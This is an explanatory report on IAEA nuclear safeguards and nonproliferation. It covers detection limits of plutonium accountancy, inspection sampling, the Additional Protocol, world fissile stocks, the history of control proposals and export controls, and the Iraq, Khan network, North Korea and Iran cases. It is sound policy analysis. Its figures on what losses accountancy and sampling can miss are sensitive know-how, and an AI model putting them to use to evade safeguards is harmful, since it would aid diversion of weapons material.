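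Better instruments would lower the smallest detectable loss in proportion to the uncertainty, so halving the uncertainty would halve that loss to 132 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg, the plant would need an uncertainty of 0.03%. With 1% uncertainty, accountancy can detect a loss that small only at a much smaller plant, one that handles up to about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

Operators can also draw up balances more often, which the industry calls near-real-time accountancy. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a loss of 22 kg within one month would be detectable, ignoring errors in measuring the plant's stock. Over a year, the benefit depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel, and if all the errors were random and independent, twelve monthly balances would reduce the detectable yearly loss to about 76 kg. But if a scale reads slightly low in January and nobody notices,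 it will probably still read low in December. Errors like that add up, and if they were the only kind, the detectable yearly loss would return to 264 kg.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

The agency therefore also watches for movement. After inspectors measure the contents of a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact when they return, they usually don't need to measure again. The simplest seals each carry unique markings, while others monitor a loop of optical fiber and log every opening. Cameras monitor the pools that hold used reactor fuel, and radiation detectors at doorways register material going past. Where the state agrees, some of this equipment sends its data straight to the agency. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, but the break doesn't prove that anything is missing, because workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency.

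At a large plutonium plant, these measures can detect much of what the yearly balance can't. Plutonium leaving the plant has to pass through a wall or a door, and detectors there don't depend on subtracting one large number from another. Inspectors can also be there most of the time, because the standard agreement allows up to 30 × √8,000, or about 2,700, person-days of routine inspection a year at such a plant, enough for seven inspectors every day.

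So the real system should detect diversions much smaller than 264 kg, but nobody can say how much smaller. Rosenthal and colleagues report that attempts to quantify the chance that surveillance will detect a diversion have failed. A government that wants to know how safe its neighbor's reprocessing plant is must therefore rely on professional judgment for every measure except the weakest, which has a precise figure.

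Most inspections are routine. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere, though they can make some visits with no notice. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and measure some of them. They use hand-held detectors to identify plutonium or uranium by its radiation, and special viewers to check for the blue glow that used fuel gives off under water. For the most accurate results, they send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

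They don't have to measure everything. The agency works out how many items to check from this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

- n is the number of items to check, rounded up.
- N is the number of items in the store.
- β is the chance of missing the loss that the inspectors are willing to accept.
- D is the smallest number of items that together hold a significant quantity.

If a store has 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, four cans hold a significant quantity. Inspectors must check 44 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, 16 cans for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. The agency uses all three levels, with the highest for the most sensitive material. The formula assumes that the inspectors will recognize a problem with any can they pick.

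Surprise makes a small number of inspections more effective. At some fuel factories, operators send each day's figures to a secure electronic mailbox before they know whether an inspector is coming, and inspectors arrive on random dates to compare the figures with the stock. At plants licensed to enrich uranium for reactor fuel, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the declared level. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

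### Whether the significant quantity is too large

Cochran, drawing on earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the agency should cut its figures for plutonium and HEU to about an eighth of their current values. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure. The critics are right about the physics. Rosenthal and colleagues write that specialists generally accept that a weapon can contain less than one significant quantity.

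The agency had no bomb designers when it chose the numbers in the 1970s, so it relied on a 1967 United Nations report and on advice from states with nuclear weapons. It tried to set the numbers at the amount a country would need for its first weapon. The agency's defenders reply that the numbers are used to plan inspections and determine how many cans to check, and that an inspector who found 3 kg missing would not ignore it.

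That is true, but an inspector is less likely to find 3 kg missing if the plan is designed to find 8 kg. In the store with 100 cans, a significant quantity of 4 kg would mean checking 69 cans instead of 44, and 1 kg would mean checking 90. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, which an underfunded agency couldn't afford and its members would fight over. This may overstate the cost, because the timing of inspections depends largely on conversion times, which would hardly change. But the extra work would still be considerable and would need more funding.

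Halving the significant quantity would not make measurements at the large reprocessing plant more accurate. The smallest detectable loss would still be 264 kg, but the agency would have to describe it as 66 significant quantities instead of 33. Governments deciding whether to allow such plants might find the new number harder to accept.

### Looking for what nobody declared

The methods described so far apply to material that a state has reported. For the first two decades of the treaty, the agency mainly checked that these reports were correct, and several governments argued that it should not do more. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a secret weapons program, even though the country had been under safeguards all along. More accurate checks of the declared material would not have uncovered the program.

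The agency's main response was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each state can choose to sign. It widens what the state must report. Besides nuclear material, the list includes:

- uranium mines;
- research on enrichment and reprocessing, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make specialized nuclear equipment;
- exports of such equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site.

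The protocol also lets inspectors into more places. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building on it with two hours' notice, and sometimes less. Elsewhere they must give a day's notice. The state can hide commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve. But the protocol forbids the agency to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it has to choose places selectively or have a question to resolve.

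Environmental sampling has made these visits much more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with very clean cotton, and a laboratory looks for grains about a thousandth of a millimeter across. The mix of isotopes in a single grain can show how highly enriched the uranium is. Because the method is so sensitive, contamination could lead to a false accusation. The agency assembles its kits in a clean room and sends at least two people, only one of whom normally touches the cotton. It can also have the team swipe their own hands and clothes before they go in, in case they are carrying particles from the last plant.

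Inspectors still have to decide which buildings to swipe. The protocol allows for sampling air, water and soil over a wide area, but only after the agency's board has approved the method. In the meantime, analysts use satellite images, many of them from commercial companies, along with trade records, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Satellite images easily show a new building at a nuclear site, but a small centrifuge plant is hard to recognize in them, so a tip or a record of an unusual purchase is probably more useful for finding one.

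Each year the agency uses all this to draw a conclusion about each state. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw it only if the state has the protocol in force and analysts have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material. This is good evidence, but it comes from a search that found nothing, so its value depends on how thoroughly the agency was able to search.

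The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. It reported that 137 of them had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol, and that 75 received the broader conclusion that all their nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 states. Their agreements, written for countries with little or no nuclear material, exempt them from an initial report and from inspections. In 2025, the IAEA counted 47 states without the protocol in force and three members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a safeguards agreement in force.

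### How much of the world's stock is covered

Most of the material that could be used directly in a bomb is outside this system. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates the stocks as of the beginning of 2025 in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*. Its estimates exclude plutonium still inside used reactor fuel.

| Material | World stock, metric tons | In weapons or available for them | Under safeguards or monitoring |
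|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | 7.8 (0.6%) |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 165 (29%) |
| Both | 1,810 | 1,240 | About 173 (under 10%) |

Even the last column is generous, because it includes about 15 tons of Russian plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor under a 1997 agreement, though IPFM thinks American inspectors probably no longer visit. Another 103 tons belong to France, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, monitors them.

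The coverage is low because the treaty requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, and those states own only about 4 tons of HEU and 47 tons of plutonium, all of it under safeguards. The five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose to, and the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have made at most limited arrangements. Inspectors are mostly looking in the right places to keep a tenth country from building a bomb. But a thief could also use material that inspectors don't watch, and if the nuclear powers agreed to deep cuts, nobody would have a verified starting figure for their stocks.

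Civilian use doesn't guarantee inspection either. Governments had declared about 379 tons of separated plutonium as civilian at the end of 2024, but only 146 tons of it were under international safeguards, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. Britain owns the largest civilian stock, 116.8 tons, and IPFM doesn't count any of it as safeguarded. The declared total grew by about 5 tons in a year, or more than 600 significant quantities. Japan owns 44.4 tons but keeps only 8.6 tons at home, with the rest in Britain and France.

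For a while, Russia and the United States were reducing their Cold War surplus. A 2000 agreement committed each country to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States had planned to dilute its surplus and bury it as waste. IPFM reports that it ended that program in May 2025 and has since made the plutonium available to industry. The American stock outside the weapons reserve is 49.4 tons, most of it still in weapon components, and only 3 tons are under IAEA safeguards.

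The change has benefits. Reactors would use up some of the plutonium, leave the rest in fuel too radioactive to steal easily, and generate electricity, which burying the plutonium would not. But companies would first have to turn the metal into fuel, which means moving it between sites and handling it as powder. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.5% at plants making plutonium fuel, so a plant processing one ton a year would have a standard deviation of 5 kg. By the same arithmetic as before, accountancy alone could reliably detect only losses of about 16.5 kg (two significant quantities) or more. Guards, seals and cameras would have to prevent or detect smaller losses, and American law doesn't depend on the IAEA to check that they do.

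## Treaties, export controls and rival explanations for slow proliferation

IAEA inspectors check nuclear plants that governments and companies own and run. The first people to study such a system in detail thought it would fail. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its best-known physicist. Their March report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The group concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

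### Ownership instead of inspection

An inspector who finds plutonium at a reactor can't tell what the owner means to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at a single gaseous diffusion plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and wouldn't know to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Worst of all, countries with their own plants would suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

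The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry: uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and research on explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and some power reactors under license. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore.

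The plan depended on uranium being a bottleneck. Barnard and colleagues wrote that uranium was physically indispensable for producing atomic energy, and that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead. They also wanted any warning to come early enough for other countries to act. In case the Authority collapsed, they proposed spreading its plants around the world so that no country would be left with all of them.

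They expected to make reactor fuel safe by "denaturing" it, so that turning the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years. This works for uranium if the country has no enrichment plant, but not for plutonium. They were more farsighted about the size of enrichment plants. They thought the plants would probably always be huge, like the one at Oak Ridge, but recognized that this was "not a law of nature".

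### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch revised it first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the new version left more of the mining to private industry, began with a survey of Soviet resources and removed the great powers' veto over punishing violators. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued for speed because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

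Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

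Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which mattered less. If a great power broke the treaty, the real remedy would be war, and a vote could not determine whether countries went to war. On December 30, 1946, the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept them from taking effect.

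Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to American bombers. Moscow didn't oppose all inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946. But Stalin had begun a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up.

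Many American officials felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for years. The United States was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets could not quickly exploit their low-grade ore. The purchases were the first attempt to stop the spread of the bomb by controlling its material, and the attempt failed in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

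### The system governments built instead

President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal replaced secrecy about nuclear technology with trade. The United States would share reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully, and an international agency, which became the IAEA, would check that they kept the promise. The arrangement restricted what recipients did with the reactors and fuel, but not what they did with the training. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes that the program sped up the spread of the ability to make bomb material.

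The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these separate promises into a general bargain. Members that renounced nuclear weapons accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and in return the treaty recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament but set no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

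The treaty doesn't ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can legally come very close to building a bomb. A member can also leave on three months' notice. Countries that never joined have no obligations under the treaty, although members may sell them nuclear material and specialized equipment only under safeguards.

That rule about sales required a list of what counted as specialized equipment. A committee of exporters began working on one in 1971 and published it in 1974. Exports on this "trigger list" require IAEA safeguards. Also in 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included France even though France had not joined the treaty. The group's guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, although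 the treaty did not prohibit such sales.

Iraq was able to buy much of what it needed for its weapons program because the items were on neither list. After inspectors uncovered the program in 1991, the suppliers added dual-use items such as precision machine tools to their controls. They also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But the guidelines are voluntary, and in 2008 the group exempted India from the safeguards requirement.

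| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| International ownership (proposed 1946) | Uranium, enrichment and plutonium production by any country | Secret mines and plants, seizure of the Authority's plants |
| Atoms for Peace (from 1953) | Military use of supplied reactors and fuel | Training, home-built plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Weapons, and unsafeguarded nuclear material in member states | Declared enrichment and reprocessing, withdrawal, non-members |
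| Trigger list and supplier guidelines (from 1974) | Exports of reactors, fuel and specialized plant | Ordinary industrial goods, sellers outside the group |
| Dual-use controls (1992) | Exports of listed machine tools, materials and electronics | Goods below the listed standard, goods a country makes itself |

None of the measures that governments adopted took dangerous plants out of national hands. By the reasoning of 1946, the system should have collapsed.

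### The forecasts and the outcome

Most early forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. The British politician Denis Healey observed in 1960 that no country able to make an atomic bomb had yet resisted the temptation. President Kennedy told reporters in March 1963 that the prospect of proliferation "haunted" him (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Kennedy's figures in the table come from the same remarks, and the other forecasts from Asterisk.

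| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949 | A Soviet bomb most likely in 1953, and in 1950 at the earliest | August 1949 |
| Defense Secretary McNamara, 1963 | Possibly eight new nuclear states by 1973 | Two: China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, 1963 | Possibly 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975 | Six, then seven |
| CIA, about 1975 | Ten more countries with the potential to build a bomb | Three since 1974: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea |

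Kennedy was warning about what might happen, partly to build support for a ban on nuclear tests. A warning that leads people to act can't be judged as a simple prediction, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome overstates the slowdown that the controls have to explain.

McNamara's list was also more accurate than the total suggests. Of the eight countries on it, China, Israel, India and South Africa built weapons, although South Africa later dismantled its six. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, were among the richest and most technically able countries in the world, so a shortage of equipment probably wasn't what stopped them.

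### How much the controls on material can explain

Japan is the clearest problem for the view that control of fissile material explains slow proliferation. It keeps more than 1,000 significant quantities of separated plutonium at home and has its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so lack of material isn't what keeps it from building a bomb. According to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some ability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge.

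The timing offers more support for export controls. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons or tested a device in the 29 years up to 1974, about one every four years. Three have done so in the 52 years since, about one every 17 years. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and American alliances matured in the same period, and by 1974 several of the most determined and capable countries already had the bomb.

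Statistical comparisons of countries give the controls some support. Matthew Kroenig found in 2009 that countries which received sensitive help, such as an enrichment plant or a bomb design, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann reported in the same year that even ordinary civilian cooperation raised the risk. Nicholas Miller disagreed about civilian programs. He argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that they make a country more capable, but also draw attention to any weapons work and give foreign governments something to cut off. Both effects could be real, in which case exporters should worry much more about selling a reprocessing plant than a power reactor.

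### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Export controls assume that a country needs foreign suppliers. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this stopped being true decades ago, because nearly all states can build the simple gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Kemp's evidence is the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and little technology, and that many or most developing countries could now do the same.

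*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the article's comparison of two plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians and perhaps $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. The generator is plausible because centrifuges use 270,000 kWh to make a significant quantity, which averages about 31 kilowatts over a year.

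A bottleneck is an input that every route needs and few can supply. Kemp disputes that only a few countries can make fissile material, but not that every bomb needs it. If he is right, fissile material is still necessary but no longer scarce for a government willing to wait.

Most of the countries that went on to seek a bomb did not build centrifuges on their own. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. If nearly any country could build centrifuges alone, it is puzzling that these governments risked relying on stolen designs and a smuggling network. They may have wanted to save time. Or the countries able to manage alone, such as Sweden and Italy, may mostly have been ones that didn't want a bomb, while the countries keenest to have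 one needed help. In that case, export controls would matter a good deal, even though they could not stop a typical industrial country.

Getting a few machines to spin is also easier than running thousands of them for years. Kemp partly agrees, saying in MIT News' *3 Questions* that knowing how to run a research and development program is still hard, and that poor institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes his conclusion as a call to rebalance policy toward what governments want, a more modest conclusion than the title of his article suggests.

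### Why capable countries stopped

Several of the rival explanations can apply to one decision, as they do in South Korea's case. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country, and President Park Chung-hee soon began a secret weapons program. South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned South Korea that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea gave up the purchase in 1976.

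Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber studied this case in 2014 as part of a wider test of security guarantees. They found that countries with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Three of the four countries on McNamara's list that did not build them were American allies, which is consistent with that finding. Britain and France are harder to explain, because they built their own weapons while in NATO. A guarantee works only if the protected government believes it, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk losing New York to defend Paris.

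Etel Solingen looks instead at how leaders stay in power. Her 2007 book *Nuclear Logics* compares East Asia with the Middle East and finds that governments whose support depends on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid the bomb, while those that rely on nationalism and a closed economy are more likely to pursue it. This helps explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan held back while North Korea, Iraq and Libya did not. But the first three relied on the United States for protection as well as trade, so we can't tell from their restraint which mattered more.

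Sanctions work through the same dependence. From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology. In 2014 Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions look useless because people judge them by the cases where governments imposed them. In his account, countries that depended on the United States mostly avoided starting a weapons program, so sanctions fell on countries with less to lose. This convincingly explains the poor visible record, but it is hard to test because a threat that succeeds leaves little evidence.

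Sweden is better evidence that norms matter. It faced the Soviet Union outside NATO, had the scientists and reactors for a bomb, and considered building one through much of the 1950s and 1960s. A public campaign turned opinion against the idea, and Sweden signed the treaty in 1968. In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which includes Sweden as a case, Maria Rost Rublee argues that the treaty and the wider taboo changed what governments thought a respectable country should want. Swedish leaders may also have expected American help in a war, despite their formal neutrality.

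All these accounts concern countries that decided against the bomb, but Jacques Hymans asks why countries that tried to build it have done so badly. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) he argues that dictators ruin such projects by bullying scientists, setting impossible deadlines and promoting loyal people over competent ones. By his count, successful programs that began before 1970 took about seven years, while later ones took about 17. Iraq spent heavily through the 1980s, when it could still buy a great deal abroad, but had no bomb by the Gulf War.

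### What could separate the explanations

Hymans's figures could equally support the view that export controls slowed nuclear programs, because the controls tightened at about the time the programs slowed. To distinguish this explanation from Hymans's, historians would need records from inside a program showing what its engineers were waiting for. The records would support the export-control explanation if a competent team lost years because it lacked one foreign part, and Hymans's if the part arrived but went unused.

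Cabinet papers could do something similar for countries that held back. The useful ones would date from before a government made its decision, because afterwards leaders have reason to describe a lack of money or material as a moral choice. It would also help to study cases in which one influence changed and the others did not. The troop withdrawal of 1971 came close, since South Korea's interest in a bomb rose while its access to technology stayed much the same. That supports the link between security guarantees and demand for weapons. The end of South Korea's program is less informative, because Washington tried to cut off supply and threatened the alliance at the same time.

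If a country secretly built a centrifuge plant without foreign designs or parts and made enough enriched uranium for a bomb, that would largely prove Kemp right. No such case is publicly known. Perhaps no country has tried, or one tried and failed, but a plant the size of a cafeteria could also have escaped notice. Statistics are unlikely to settle the question, because only ten countries have built nuclear weapons and the proposed causes tend to occur together.

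### Time and warning

The most defensible position combines the two sides, holding that controls on material seldom stop a determined government but do slow it down and force it to take steps that outsiders can notice. Other governments can use that time to dissuade it. South Korea needed a reprocessing plant and had to ask France for one, which gave the United States several years to act and an obvious place to apply pressure. If a bomb had required only a good design, the United States might not have learned of the program until South Korea tested one.

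Delay also gives a country time to change its mind. Suppose a government pursuing a bomb has a 5% chance each year of losing interest or losing power to people who don't want one. The chance that its program is still going is 70% after seven years (0.95⁷) and 42% after 17. If controls lengthened the time needed to build a bomb from seven years to 17, ten such programs would produce about four new nuclear states instead of seven, even if the controls never made a bomb impossible. Something like this happened in Argentina and Brazil. The armed forces of both countries backed secret enrichment work, but civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, before either country had a bomb, and by 1991 the two had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

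The benefit depends on somebody using the time. France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant in 1978, but Pakistan was already working on centrifuges, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the United States wanted Pakistan's help too much to press it hard. Warning times are also getting shorter as the technology improves. If a government could build a small centrifuge plant and a bomb in two years, the same 5% would leave a 90% chance that it still wanted the bomb when it was ready. If the plant stayed hidden, nobody abroad would know to try to dissuade that government.

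## Where control of fissile material has failed

Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, ran a secret enrichment program in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the country about twice a year. The inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, to count the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. But they entered only the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site.

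Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraq had put much of its effort into enriching uranium with large electromagnets. Few analysts thought to look for this method because the United States had dropped it as wasteful after using it in the Manhattan Project. The program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. A defector described the magnets, and American laboratories found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. That June, inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the magnets away, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

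By then Iraq had spent billions of dollars and produced little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. Safeguards had failed to detect the program, but the difficulty of enrichment had delayed it. The declared fuel was the more urgent danger. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to extract the HEU from that fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found all of it in place, and American bombing stopped the work in January.

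The IAEA let inspectors see more and also required countries to disclose new plants earlier. Since 1992, a country has had to disclose a plant as soon as it decides to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The new powers worked well in Iraq. In March 2003, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. He turned out to be right, but the United States and Britain insisted that there was such a program and invaded that month.

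### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building a bomb did not violate it. Pakistan got centrifuge technology because European companies and governments failed to protect it. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 for a Dutch company that helped develop Urenco's centrifuges. In 1975 his employer grew suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work, and that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to see what he would do.

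Pakistan then bought parts and machine tools across Europe, many of which were not on any export control list. The United States cut off aid in 1979 and restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A 1985 law allowed the aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so every year until 1990, when Bush refused.

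From about 1987, Khan and his suppliers also sold centrifuge technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received documents describing a bomb design. Safeguards are poorly suited to catching this trade because inspectors track uranium and plutonium, while the network mostly sold enrichment equipment. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the network by about 2000, but they watched it for about three years to identify its members, and its customers kept receiving goods during that time. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its program two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

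That April the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export controls and to outlaw helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody has since exposed a private network of this size. Perhaps the controls work better now, but the most important customers, Iran and North Korea, also no longer need a supplier because they have been making their own centrifuges for years.

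### North Korea

Within months of being let into North Korea, inspectors found that it had misreported how often it had separated plutonium. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples from Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two places where it thought North Korea kept waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the treaty.

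Detection had worked well, but the response by governments failed. China would not support harsh penalties, and the United States chose to bargain. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production, with inspectors present, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on enrichment and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The UN then imposed heavy sanctions, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations.

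Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency returned to Yongbyon in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The agency has since relied on satellite images and published material, from which it can still learn a good deal. In June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board about a new building at Yongbyon that resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital. In March 2026 he reported that the building was complete on the outside and had power and cooling similar to Kangson's, according to Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the think tank CSIS. Three months later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) describes Grossi's conclusion that the interior matched the building at Yongbyon.

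The agency had therefore spotted the plant a year before Kim showed it off. Knowing what Kangson looked like helped, and the agency might have missed a plant that was underground or had a different shape. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) gives the agency's estimate that the new building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium step by step.

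VERTIC, a British verification group, estimates that North Korea's plants can now make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). At 90% enrichment, that contains 337 kg of uranium-235, or between 13 and 14 significant quantities. North Korea has around 60 warheads. The estimate is of capacity and is based partly on photographs, so actual production could be well below it. Production could also be higher, because the estimate covers only Yongbyon and Kangson. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that a South Korean minister said in 2025, before the new plant opened, that four enrichment facilities were running every day. By late October 2026, North Korea had also finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon.

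### Iran up to June 2025

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from the Khan network and hid its enrichment work for almost two decades. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow. As in Iraq, routine inspection missed the early undeclared work.

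In a 2015 deal with six other powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor the workshops that made centrifuges. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and from 2019 Iran broke the limits one after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Two months later it started enriching to 60%. The inspectors measured and reported each increase, so it was the political bargain that failed.

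On June 12, 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock on June 13 at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' past output. Iran stored the uranium as a gas containing fluorine, which these weights exclude. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains 440.9 × 0.6 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had 264.5 / 25 = 10.6 significant quantities, the source of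 the common figure of "about ten bombs".

The rest of the stock gets less attention. Like the earlier enrichment figures, the table assumes a small plant that would need a year to make one significant quantity from natural uranium.

| Enrichment | Uranium in gas form | Significant quantities it could yield | Time to finish all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 10.5 | 3 months |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 1.5 | 7 weeks |
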